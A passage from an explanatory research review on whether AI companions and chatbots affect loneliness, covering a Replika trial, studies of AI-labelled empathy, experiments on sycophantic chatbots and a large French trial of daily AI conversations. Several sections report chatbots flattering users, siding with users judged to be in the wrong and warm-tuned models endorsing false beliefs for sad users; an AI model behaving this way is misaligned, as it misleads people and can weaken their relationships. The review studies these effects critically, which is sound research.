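Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof, and both groups did their task on more than six days a week. The analysis covers the 155 who finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games. Both tasks involved typing alone on a device, so a difference between the groups would probably come from the chatbot rather than from a new daily routine.

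The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which the researchers measured with 18 questions about things like friendship and belonging. A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The researchers asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive or identifying, which may have kept their conversations shallower than those of many real users.

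The Replika group did report more desire to connect on day 7, averaging 1.95 on a five-point scale compared with 1.46 in the games group. The gap was similar on day 14 and had disappeared by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a desire to connect with other people, but the questions don't specify human company, so someone who wanted to chat with Replika could also score higher.

People with a stronger desire to connect saw more of a mind in Replika (rank correlation ρ = 0.40), but people who were lonelier at the start did not (ρ = 0.03). With 78 users, the 95% intervals run from about 0.19 to 0.57 for desire to connect and from about −0.19 to 0.25 for loneliness. Some participants also attributed a mind to the word games, perhaps because they treated the games as an opponent, but desire to connect did not predict this (ρ = 0.07).

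Participants rated how their daily task had affected their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends, from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful). The researchers first scored impact as the distance from the neutral answer of 4, so someone who answered 6 to both questions and someone who answered 2 to both would each score 2. Among Replika users, this impact score correlated at 0.52 with anthropomorphism. When the researchers kept the direction of the answers, people who saw more of a mind in their companion also reported more positive effects, and the correlation rose from 0.61 on day 7 to 0.71 on day 21.

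The researchers also grouped Replika users by loneliness, mental health, self-esteem and similar measures. The 31 more vulnerable users did not report larger effects than the other 47.

Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Of the Replika users, 14 (22%) had kept using it after the trial, compared with 40 of the word-game players (62%). At the time of the survey, six people were still using Replika and 26 were still playing the game. This is evidence that three weeks with a companion won't make a typical person dependent on it. But these participants had joined a paid study rather than sought out a companion, so people who download one because they want a relationship might find it harder to stop.

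### The mediation model

Guingrich and Graziano think that people who see a mind in a chatbot use the same mental habits with it as they do with other people. Talking to it then becomes practice for dealing with people. A user might get used to explaining her feelings to the chatbot and find it easier to explain them to her husband. She might also get used to a companion that never needs anything and lose patience with her husband when he does.

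To test whether anthropomorphism is a mediator between desire to connect and social impact, they used a model with two equations:

$$M = i_1 + aX + e_1$$

$$Y = i_2 + c'X + bM + e_2$$

Here $X$ is a person's desire to connect, $M$ is how much of a mind they see in the chatbot, and $Y$ is the size of the impact they report. The constants $i_1$ and $i_2$ are intercepts, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are error terms. The product $ab$ is the part of the link between desire and impact that runs through anthropomorphism, and $c'$ is the rest.

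For Replika users, $a$ was 0.54 and $b$ was 0.30. If the estimates are in points on the original scales, the model predicts that a user who scores one point higher than another on desire to connect will score 0.54 points higher on anthropomorphism. Each point of anthropomorphism goes with 0.30 points more impact, so this path adds 0.54 × 0.30, or about 0.16 points. The direct path adds another 0.13, for a total of 0.29. Anthropomorphism therefore accounts for about 57% of the total, using unrounded figures. That percentage is very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the 0.16 runs from 0.03 to 0.33.

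In the word-games group, $a$ was only 0.08, so the path through anthropomorphism was close to zero. But $b$ was 0.31, almost the same as for Replika. People who saw more of a mind in a word game also said it had affected their social lives more, even though word games don't let people practise conversation. Perhaps some people gave high ratings to whatever they had been using, which could explain part of the link for Replika too.

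### Why the model doesn't establish cause

The researchers randomly chose who used Replika, but not who saw a mind in it. People who already liked AI, and those who already believed it could plan and act, tended to see more of a mind in Replika. They would probably also be more willing to say it had helped them. If enthusiasm for AI correlated at 0.5 with both anthropomorphism and reported impact, it would by itself produce a correlation of 0.25 between the two, about half the correlation observed in the trial.

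Feeling an impact from a companion could also lead people to anthropomorphize it. A man who patches up a quarrel with his brother after talking it over with Replika may conclude that Replika understood him. Participants reported anthropomorphism and impact on the same days, so the surveys can't show which came first. A model with the two reversed would fit the data equally well. In that model, the impact people felt would account for about a third of the link between desire to connect and anthropomorphism, by a rough calculation from the trial's figures.

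Users also judged the outcome themselves. People who saw more of a mind in Replika said it had helped their relationships, but they did not score higher on social health. That test compared people's average scores, not how much they had changed, so it could have missed improvement among people who started out low. Still, users may misjudge a companion's effects. For example, someone who sees her friends less often and doesn't miss them might call the app helpful, but her friends might disagree.

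Other research has the same weakness. In the five-week chatbot experiment in which 89 people grew more attached to AI, those who saw it as more humanlike were also more attached, but the researchers did not control how humanlike it seemed. Guingrich and Graziano also cite an experiment by Kim and McGill that did vary how humanlike a machine seemed. People who watched a video of a robot dancing were later more willing to accept inhumane treatment of service workers than people who watched a robot moving objects. This suggests that humanlike machines can worsen how people regard other humans, but the participants only watched a video.

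### Excluded people and humanlike products

Mourey, Olson and Yoon (2017), in *Products as Pals*, tested whether a humanlike product can take the place of human contact. In four experiments, they first made participants feel left out. Some wrote about an experience such as being stood up for the prom. Others played an online game of catch in which the other players, actually computer programs, soon stopped throwing them the ball.

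People who feel excluded usually try to restore their connections. They exaggerate how many Facebook friends they have, plan more time with family and friends, and become more willing to help others. Excluded participants did less of this if they had used a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner that seemed to be smiling, or had thought about their phone in human terms, such as how much it helps them. A better mood did not explain the difference. The researchers think the products partly met a need for social assurance.

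The effect weakened when the researchers pointed out that the product was not alive. Jenny Olson said in the University of Kansas release *Products can be pals when you're lonely, but it may cost you* (2017) that it went away as soon as they acknowledged to people that the Roomba looked as if it was smiling. The reminder changed only how people thought about the vacuum cleaner, so the experiments are better evidence than the Replika trial that seeing something as alive can change its effects.

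However, they measured what people said and planned in a single session, not whether anyone called a friend that week. A weaker urge to seek company may also be harmless if it comes from feeling better. And a phone may comfort people because it reminds them of the friends they reach through it.

It is unclear whether a companion app would work in the same way. A Roomba's only human feature is its apparent smile, so pointing that out leaves people little to respond to. A chatbot's users already know it is a machine, and it keeps giving relevant, sympathetic answers after they are reminded. In the World Economic Forum's *In a connected world, people are feeling lonelier*, Olson similarly suggested that the limit may no longer apply as products become more realistic. But the Replika trial gives no sign that a chatbot reduces the desire for company. In the first two weeks, Replika users reported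 more of that desire than the word-game players did. However, they had not been excluded just beforehand, and a weekly survey might miss a brief drop after each chat.

*The effect of social exclusion on consumer preference* (2017) reports three related studies in which socially excluded people had a stronger preference for humanlike brands. The strength of this preference depended on whether they had a chance to connect with other people. The same AI companion might therefore affect someone with friends nearby differently from someone with nobody to call.

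### When people know that a reply came from AI

Other experiments vary who people think wrote a message. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak had people describe a difficult situation and then read a reply from a person or an AI, with a label that was sometimes false. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. The two effects roughly cancelled out. When the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard by the AI and the humans, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

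Rubin, Li and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 people for *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025). An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, than participants who thought an AI had written theirs. In the first study, empathy ratings differed by 0.34 standard deviations, so if one person were picked at random from each group, the one who believed a human wrote the reply would give the higher rating about 60% of the time.

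Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated that study with 272 people and a newer model, and found that the label made a slightly larger difference (d = 0.47). People who knew the reply came from AI still rated its empathy above 8 out of 10 on average. The label most affected whether the writer seemed to share their feelings and care about them. It had a smaller effect on whether the writer seemed to understand them, and that effect could be due to chance. This fits the idea that people doubt a machine's feelings more than its understanding of what they said.

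Labels also affect how close people feel to a conversation partner. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, 334 people in Germany exchanged answers to personal questions with a partner described as either a human or an AI. The partner's answers came from the same prepared set either way. Closeness rose during the exchange in both groups, but ended lower among people who thought they were talking to an AI (3.72 versus 4.17 on a nine-point scale). This group also wrote shorter answers, and people who wrote less felt less close. Some of the label's effect may therefore come from people writing less when they think their partner is an AI.

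The strongest counter-evidence comes from *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), in which participants rated relationship advice meant for somebody else. In the first experiment, labelling the advice as AI made no statistically significant difference, although average ratings were slightly lower on every measure. In the second, the researchers repeated the label on every page, and participants rated advice labelled as AI lower for quality and for seeming to share the reader's feelings. An earlier experiment, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, found a similarly small effect.

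| Study | People compared | What they judged | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues, Study 1a | 725 | A reply about their own experience | Less empathic (d = 0.34) |
| Zhao | 272 | A reply about their own experience | Less empathic (d = 0.47) |
| *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* | 334 | A partner who answered personal questions | Less close (d of about 0.25) |
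| *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* | 700 | Medical advice | Less empathic (d = 0.27) |
| Festor and colleagues, Experiment 1 | 641 | Advice for somebody else | No significant effect |
| Festor and colleagues, Experiment 2 | 500 | Advice for somebody else | Less sharing of feelings (d = 0.21) |

The label seems to matter more when people receive a reply about their own troubles than when they judge advice for a stranger. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that people in real need of empathy might respond differently from their participants. This matters for companions because their users often ask for comfort.

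Labeling a reply as human or AI changes more than how much of a mind people see behind it. A person who writes back has given up a few minutes to do so, and the reader may value that. Someone could believe a chatbot is conscious and still think it gave up nothing to reply. Companion users also already know they are talking to AI, so comparing a human with an AI can't show what happens when one user sees more of a mind in the same AI than another does.

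It is also unclear whether the AI label reduces the benefit of a conversation or only the ratings people give it. In De Freitas and colleagues' 15-minute experiment, people who took the AI for a person did not clearly benefit more than those who knew it was an AI. In another experiment, described in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people who talked about their feelings for 25 minutes benefited whether they believed their partner was an AI or a human.

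People can also prefer a human and still be comforted by a machine. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose repeatedly between accurately labelled human and AI replies. Participants chose humans more often, but when they chose the AI, they rated its replies higher and felt more heard. Doubts about a chatbot's feelings may therefore deter people from turning to one more than they reduce the comfort it gives.

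### A direct test on companions

To test whether seeing a mind in a companion changes its effects, researchers would have to vary only how much of a mind people see in it. One approach is to make some chatbots more humanlike than others, as in an experiment reported in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025). People saw the more humanlike versions as more like a person, but in a game with real money, they entrusted almost the same amount to the least and most humanlike versions (d = 0.002). The effects on trust and engagement varied between countries, so the near-zero average could combine increases in some countries with decreases in others.

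But a more humanlike chatbot may also be warmer or more fun to talk to. If its users became more attached, the researchers wouldn't know whether the apparent mind or the better conversation caused it. A cleaner test would give everyone the same companion with the same instructions. One group would regularly read a short explanation of why the companion's expressions of feeling are not good evidence that it feels anything, and the other would read an equally long text about an unrelated feature. The results would have a practical use because some laws now require companies to give users a simpler reminder that they are talking to AI.

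The researchers would first have to check that the explanation changed how much of a mind people saw in the companion. They could then track loneliness, records of calls and messages to friends, and distress during a few days without the app, which would be better evidence than asking users whether the companion had helped. They should also measure people's desire to connect at the start, because the explanation might comfort one user by making the app seem less demanding and hurt another who had relied on its affection.

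Such a trial would need many more people than Guingrich and Graziano had. Suppose the explanation lowered anthropomorphism by half a standard deviation, and each standard deviation of anthropomorphism changed loneliness by 0.3 standard deviations. The two groups would then differ in loneliness by only 0.15 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 700 people in each group to finish the trial.

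## Does agreeable AI affect lonely people more?

No experiment has tested whether a sycophantic companion affects lonely people more than other people. The closest evidence comes from a three-week study in which people who discussed personal problems with a sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who used a neutral one. The effects were no larger in people with weaker social networks, but people with weak networks are not necessarily lonely, and the study was too small to rule out a moderate difference. Lonely people may also receive more agreement from chatbots, and so be affected more even if they are no more sensitive to it.

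### Three versions of one chatbot

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies run with 3,075 Americans between January and April 2026. The chatbots all used the same version of GPT-4o, with identical instructions on tone, format and conversational style, and differed only in how they treated the user's views.

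The researchers told the sycophantic version to agree with users and support their reasoning. For the neutral version, the model drafted a reply with no instructions about taking sides. Ordinary training already favours agreement, so the researchers added a second step to remove any validating language from the draft. The challenging version had the same instructions as the neutral one, plus a hidden exchange in which the user appeared to ask the model to point out flaws and contradictions.

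Suppose a man writes that he has stopped answering a friend who complains all the time. The sycophantic version of the AI might tell him he is right to protect his energy. The neutral version might describe how each of them could see the silence, and the challenging version might ask whether the friend knows why he stopped answering.

Comparing an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one is fairer than comparing it with a critical one, because criticism could have its own effects. But few people use a chatbot that offers no validation. The results therefore show the effect of adding agreement to an unusually impartial chatbot. Switching between two ordinary products would probably make less difference.

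### From one conversation to three weeks

In the first study, 228 people described a personal problem and rated how much they would value different kinds of support with it, either from someone close or from an AI. Support from someone close was valued much more when it was emotional (d = 0.77), and more when it was esteem support, meaning validation and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64). They valued information roughly equally from both.

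The next two studies examined what people get from a single conversation and how it changes their expectations of a friend, partner or relative they would normally confide in. In the fourth, which lasted three weeks, 1,364 participants used one of the three versions or no AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each. The table compares the sycophantic version with the neutral one.

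| Participants | Outcome | Effect of sycophancy (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 391, one conversation | Emotional support from the AI | 0.54 |
| 391, one conversation | Esteem support from the AI | 0.73 |
| 391, one conversation | Information from the AI | 0.07 (not significant) |
| 592, one conversation | Expected effort to be understood by a confidant | 0.18 |
| 592, one conversation | Feeling they had talked about the problem enough | 0.26 |
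| 1,364 in four groups, three weeks | Inclination to ask the AI for advice, relative to friends and family | 0.19 |
| 1,364 in four groups, three weeks | Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 |
| 1,364 in four groups, three weeks | Time spent with others | −0.03 (not significant) |

Sycophantic AI gave people more of what they mainly seek from those close to them, without seeming any more informative. People then expected to need more effort to make a confidant understand. The researchers didn't check whether anyone went on to talk to a confidant, or how the conversation went. Someone who feels she has talked enough about her boss may skip the subject at dinner with her sister and have a nicer evening.

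Over the three weeks, people in the sycophantic group became nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to their chatbot as to friends and family. The difference from the neutral group was 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. It appeared early and persisted, with little sign that the preference kept growing. But people felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations.

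Satisfaction with social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. A random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, felt about equally understood by them, and did not differ in mood. So the study offers no evidence that three weeks with a sycophantic AI makes people withdraw from others.

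It is also unclear whether sycophantic AI lowered satisfaction or neutral AI raised it, because the researchers measured satisfaction during the three weeks and the group without AI answered only the first and last surveys. Hearing both sides of their problems may have helped users of the neutral AI get on better with people. The researchers were also likelier to find an effect because they chose conversation topics in which the user had done or was considering something unwise, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

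### Friends compared with the chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues think people became less satisfied because the chatbot changed their standard of comparison. Users of the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI. Among users of the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points. Someone used to a chatbot that seems to understand at once may start to see a husband who needs a story told twice as a poor listener.

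A mediation model partly supports this explanation. The gap was 0.43 points narrower in the sycophantic group, and in the model, this narrowing accounts for 0.079 points of lost satisfaction, or about 41% of the 0.19-point difference between the groups. That implies about 0.18 points less satisfaction for each point of narrowing. The remaining difference was no longer statistically significant, but it was still more than half of the total.

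The model would give a similar result if nobody compared their friends with the chatbot. Let $H$ be how understood a person feels by other people and $A$ how understood they feel by the AI, so that the gap is

$$G = H - A$$

Suppose satisfaction depends only on $H$ and rises by 0.37 points for each point of $H$, because people enjoy seeing friends who make them feel understood. If $H$ and $A$ vary independently and by the same amount, half of the variation in $G$ comes from $H$. Satisfaction will then appear to rise by about 0.18 points for each point of $G$. Sycophantic AI raises $A$ and so narrows the gap by 0.43 points. In the model, this narrowing will appear to lower satisfaction by 0.43 × 0.18, or about 0.08 points. This matches the reported figure, even though $A$ has no effect on satisfaction in this example.

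Ibrahim and colleagues also found that feeling understood by the AI did not explain the drop by itself. They take this as a sign that the comparison between the AI and friends matters. But if people were judging their friends against the chatbot, those who felt most understood by it should have been less satisfied with their friends, unless some people give high ratings to everything. A model with $H$ and $A$ entered separately would be a better test. Only the explanation is in doubt, because the difference in satisfaction comes from random assignment.

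The team also tested, with a further 1,099 people, whether the chatbot could have turned users against the people they had described. Compared with neutral AI, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less, but twelve conversations might have a different effect.

### Whether people prefer agreement

In the fifth study, 500 people had short conversations with all three versions, unlabeled and in random order, and chose which they would most like to keep talking to. More than half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version more often praised its objectivity.

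People don't always prefer more agreeable AI. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that included investing money and sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with either an ordinary chatbot or one told to be more sycophantic. They found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable.

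The ordinary chatbot in that experiment was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it, and the extra instructions increased this to 59 points. People may therefore like some agreement, but not much more than the ordinary chatbot gave, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to the preferred level. They compared 54 other models and found no clear rise in sycophancy over time. The preferred level could be higher in a companion, because someone describing a divorce may want comfort, while a person deciding how to invest wants the right answer.

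They also found that a sycophantic chatbot can improve people's judgement. On average, talking to the ordinary chatbot moved people 0.22 standard deviations away from their initial leaning, apparently because it also gave them information they had missed. Of 249 researchers surveyed beforehand, 82% had predicted the opposite. Making the chatbot more sycophantic reduced this benefit but did not leave people more extreme than those who had no chatbot.

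Trust also depends on how a chatbot agrees. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) reports an experiment with 224 people in which a chatbot that adapted its position to the user's lost trust if it also paid compliments, but gained trust if it kept a neutral tone. Obvious flattery may make people wary. It is unknown whether lonely people are quicker or slower to notice it.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

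Agreement can do more damage when the user is in the wrong. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 AI models with human advice-givers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit community where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

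The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined they had written such a post and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two chatbots for eight rounds. The instructions, given in an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the reverse.

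After the live conversation, people who had talked to the approving version felt more in the right, by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour, by 0.49 points. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, where participants also wrote a message to the other person. In those messages, 50% of participants who had read an approving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

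Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments had no neutral version. Part of the difference may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves rather than approval making them self-righteous. The 1,099-person experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues did use a neutral comparison and found no change in blame. It measured somewhat different things, but it suggests that the disapproving chatbot contributed to Cheng and colleagues' results.

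The "dependence" in the paper's title is also weaker than emotional dependence. Participants trusted the approving chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it for similar questions (by 0.61 points in the live experiment). The researchers did not ask whether anyone needed it for comfort or would be upset to lose it.

A sycophantic chatbot may not have to seem human to influence people. In one experiment, researchers wrote some replies in a warm, informal style and others in a machine-like one. In another, they told some participants that a person had written the reply. Neither change significantly altered how much approval affected people's sense of being right or their willingness to make amends. Agreement could therefore influence lonely people even if they don't attribute more of a mind to chatbots than other people do. However, these participants read only one reply and had no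 relationship with the AI.

Approval had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective and, in one experiment, on people with positive attitudes to AI. The article's list of traits also includes demographics and personality, but not loneliness. Even if lonely people responded in the same way as others, they could lose more. Someone who loses a friend by refusing to apologise has nine left if they started with ten, but only one if they started with two.

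### Warm models and sad users

Companies design AI companions to be warm, and training a model to be warm can make it more sycophantic. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their meaning. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the models questions with checkable answers about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

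The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. When the user stated a false belief, the difference was 11 points. For example, a warm model might console a user who felt down and thought the Earth was flat, then agree that it was. The researchers' definition of a warm style included validating language, so the models may have learned some agreement directly from the training data.

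Retraining alone can't explain the result. The team also trained three of the models on the same replies rewritten in a cold style, and their error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the original models' to 3 points higher. Telling a model to be warm, without retraining it, also produced more errors, though the effect was smaller and less consistent.

The most relevant finding for lonely users is that warm models lost more accuracy when users expressed sadness. Their error rate was 11.9 points higher than the original models' on those questions, compared with 7.4 points higher on plain questions. Expressions of happiness and anger made no significant difference. A lonely person who mentions feeling low might therefore get a less accurate answer than a cheerful person who asks the same question. But loneliness is different from sadness, and the researchers added scripted sentences to factual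 questions, while real users rarely confide their feelings and then ask a quiz question.

Data on real conversations point the same way. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked for personal advice. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. Relationship conversations made up 12% of the total, which implies a rate of about 7% for the rest. Someone who asked only about relationships would therefore encounter sycophancy three to four times as often as someone who never asked about them. Sycophancy was also twice as common when users pushed back (18%, compared with 9%).

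Anthropic trained its next models on relationship scenarios and reports that one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor in a test built from difficult relationship conversations. Anthropic used its own AI to grade its own models, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. The analysis also didn't measure users' loneliness, so it can't show whether lonely people ask about relationships more than others do.

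If they do, or if they more often say they are sad, lonely people could receive more agreement without being more sensitive to it. Suppose every sycophantic reply has the same small effect on everyone, but a lonely user gets 25 in every 100 conversations and another user gets 7. The lonely user would be affected more than three times as much. The experiments by Ibrahim's and Cheng's teams couldn't detect this because they assigned participants to a fixed kind of chatbot, regardless of what participants said about themselves.

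### Why the null result is weak evidence

In the three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues ran preplanned tests of whether some people were more sensitive than others. They found that the effects did not vary with the strength of people's social networks, their agreeableness or their prior trust in AI advice. They conclude that sycophancy can affect typical users and not only vulnerable ones. The results support that conclusion but provide much less evidence on whether lonely people are affected more.

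One reason is that a person's social network doesn't measure how lonely they are. A student with a full calendar who feels that nobody really knows her would count as well connected in this analysis, but an understanding chatbot might still appeal to her strongly.

The tests also covered only the study's four primary outcomes. Satisfaction with social interactions was an exploratory measure, so the published result doesn't show whether satisfaction dropped more for people with weak networks. Among the primary outcomes, sycophancy had a clear effect only on the preference for AI advice. The others, such as intellectual humility, barely differed between the sycophantic and neutral groups.

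The most serious problem is sample size. With two groups of equal size, the total number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ is

$$N = \frac{4(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{31.4}{d^2}$$

For $d = 0.2$, that is about 785 people. To find out whether sycophancy affects lonely people more, researchers must estimate its effect twice, once in the lonelier half of the sample and once in the other half, and subtract. Each estimate uses half as many people, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one uncertain estimate from another doubles the variance again. Detecting a difference of $\delta$ between the two effects therefore takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size:

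$$N = \frac{16(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{125.6}{\delta^2}$$

If the four groups were about equal in size, roughly 680 people used the sycophantic or neutral version. The table shows what a study of that size could detect in three cases, each with an average effect of 0.2.

| Effect in the lonelier half (d) | Effect in the other half (d) | Chance of detecting the difference with 680 people | People needed for an 80% chance |
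|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.00 | 74% | 785 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 26% | 3,140 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 10% | 12,560 |

The study would probably have detected a difference if sycophancy affected only the lonelier half. But if the effect were three times as large in lonely people as in others, the study would have had about a three in four chance of missing the difference. Researchers can detect such differences somewhat more easily by using each person's exact loneliness score instead of splitting the sample. In the last case, this would reduce the number of participants needed to about 8,000, if scores follow a bell curve and the effect rises steadily with loneliness.

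The chatbot was also an adviser, with no name, no shared history and no memory of the last conversation. Memory may matter a lot to people who use AI for comfort. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) used diaries, interviews and chat transcripts to study 24 people who turned to AI for emotional support at least weekly. Personalised replies made the AI feel familiar, which was one of the main reasons they trusted it. Its positive, personal language also seemed to make them less likely to keep in mind that it was a machine. The study was small and had no comparison group, but it suggests that agreement from a companion that remembers a user's troubles could have a stronger effect than agreement from a stranger.

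Agreeable AI could plausibly affect lonely people either more or less than others. A lonely person has fewer people to question what the chatbot says, and may feel so poorly understood by others that a sycophantic AI comes to make them feel more understood than people do. If someone initially rated other people 0.2 points above the AI, and the gap shifted by as much as it did in the study, they would end up rating the AI 0.23 points higher. But a person who is already unhappy with their social life has less satisfaction to lose, and someone who has learned to distrust people may distrust praise as well.

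### Crossing loneliness with sycophancy

Guingrich and Graziano measured loneliness in a trial of a real companion, but everyone in their chatbot group used the same Replika. Ibrahim's team varied sycophancy but tested an AI adviser rather than a companion. A direct test would combine the two designs by recruiting lonely and non-lonely people and randomly assigning each a sycophantic or neutral companion.

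Both versions should have the same name, memory and warmth, and show the same interest in a bond with the user, since relationship-seeking is a separate trait. If a user described a quarrel in which she walked out on her brother, the sycophantic companion would tell her she was right to do so. The neutral one would express just as much sympathy but also ask what her brother had expected.

Keeping warmth constant would be hard, because training for warmth can also increase agreement. The researchers could check whether they had succeeded using *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire that scores uncritical agreement separately from excitement. People rated highly sycophantic chatbots far higher on it than less sycophantic ones (d = 2.32). In its validation experiment, the chatbots differed by 2.17 standard deviations on agreement and by 0.46 on excitement. A good pair of companions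 would differ about as much on agreement but hardly at all on excitement.

Recruiting only the loneliest and least lonely people would make the trial affordable. If researchers screened about 15,500 people with the UCLA loneliness scale and invited only the top and bottom tenths, about 3,100 would start the trial. If 16% then dropped out, as among chatbot users in the three-week study, about 2,600 would finish. That would be enough to detect a difference that would require 12,560 people if the whole sample were split into lonelier and less lonely halves. This again assumes that the effect rises steadily with loneliness. If it were strongest among moderately lonely people, who may still hope for company, comparing the extremes would miss it.

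Random assignment would show whether sycophancy affected each group, but not whether loneliness caused any difference between them. Lonely people are more likely to be depressed or to live alone, and either might make them more sensitive to agreement. The researchers should measure both, along with the desire to connect, which can be low in people who have been lonely for years. The main outcome should be emotional dependence on the companion, which neither Ibrahim's nor Cheng's experiments measured.

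A second part of the trial could give everyone the same ordinary companion and record how often it agreed without good reason. This would show whether lonely people receive more sycophancy, while the first part would show whether the same amount affects them more. A developer could address this difference in treatment by training the model to respond as honestly to sad users as to cheerful ones, but that would not be enough to protect lonely people if they were more sensitive to the same replies.

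## Does regular use leave people lonelier?

Regular use of AI probably leaves people slightly lonelier on average. In the largest trial, French adults who had a personal conversation with an AI every day for four weeks ended up lonelier than those who carried on as usual. Smaller trials found that a chatbot affected loneliness no more than a one-sentence journal entry or a word game did, but they could easily have been too small to detect a slight effect. Surveys that followed people for a year give fairly good evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots, and weaker evidence that chatbots then add to their loneliness. Most of these studies concern general assistants, so they are less informative about apps built for companionship.

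### A month of daily conversations

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, randomly assigned French adults either to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, such as ChatGPT, or to continue as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. The group that continued as usual shows how much loneliness would have changed over the month without the daily conversations.

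The *Pre-Analysis Plan*, written before the main trial, set out opposing predictions. Talking through a problem every day might help people resolve it or keep them dwelling on it. Comfort from an AI might leave people with more energy for their friends or take their friends' place.

The results supported the more pessimistic prediction in both cases. By the end of the month, people in the AI group had become lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives than the others. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time in person with friends and family. Yet they rated the conversations as pleasant, so relief just after a conversation is apparently a poor guide to its longer-term effects.

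The effect may be very small. The researchers planned for about 8,000 people to finish, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. With a difference that small, a random person from the AI group would be lonelier than a random person from the other group about 52% of the time. So the trial is much better evidence that daily conversations increase loneliness than that a typical user would notice.

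It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from AI. The researchers told people to talk about their experiences, feelings and concerns, and thinking about one's troubles every day might make anyone feel worse. A third group that wrote about its troubles without AI would have helped to show how much the AI contributed. The researchers never saw the conversations, so they can't tell whether some kinds did more harm than others.

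Louis Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that talking to an AI may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, making people a little less inclined to go out or call somebody. The plan raises a similar possibility, that an AI takes the user's side in a quarrel and makes it harder to patch up. If that happened often, sycophancy would explain part of the rise in loneliness, but the trial didn't vary how agreeable the AI was.

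### A chatbot or a fellow student

The University of British Columbia trial that compared a chatbot with a one-sentence journal entry also had a third group, which texted another student. Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many have left old friends behind and haven't yet made new ones. The chatbot, Sam, ran on GPT-4o mini and had instructions to listen actively, show empathy and be a supportive friend.

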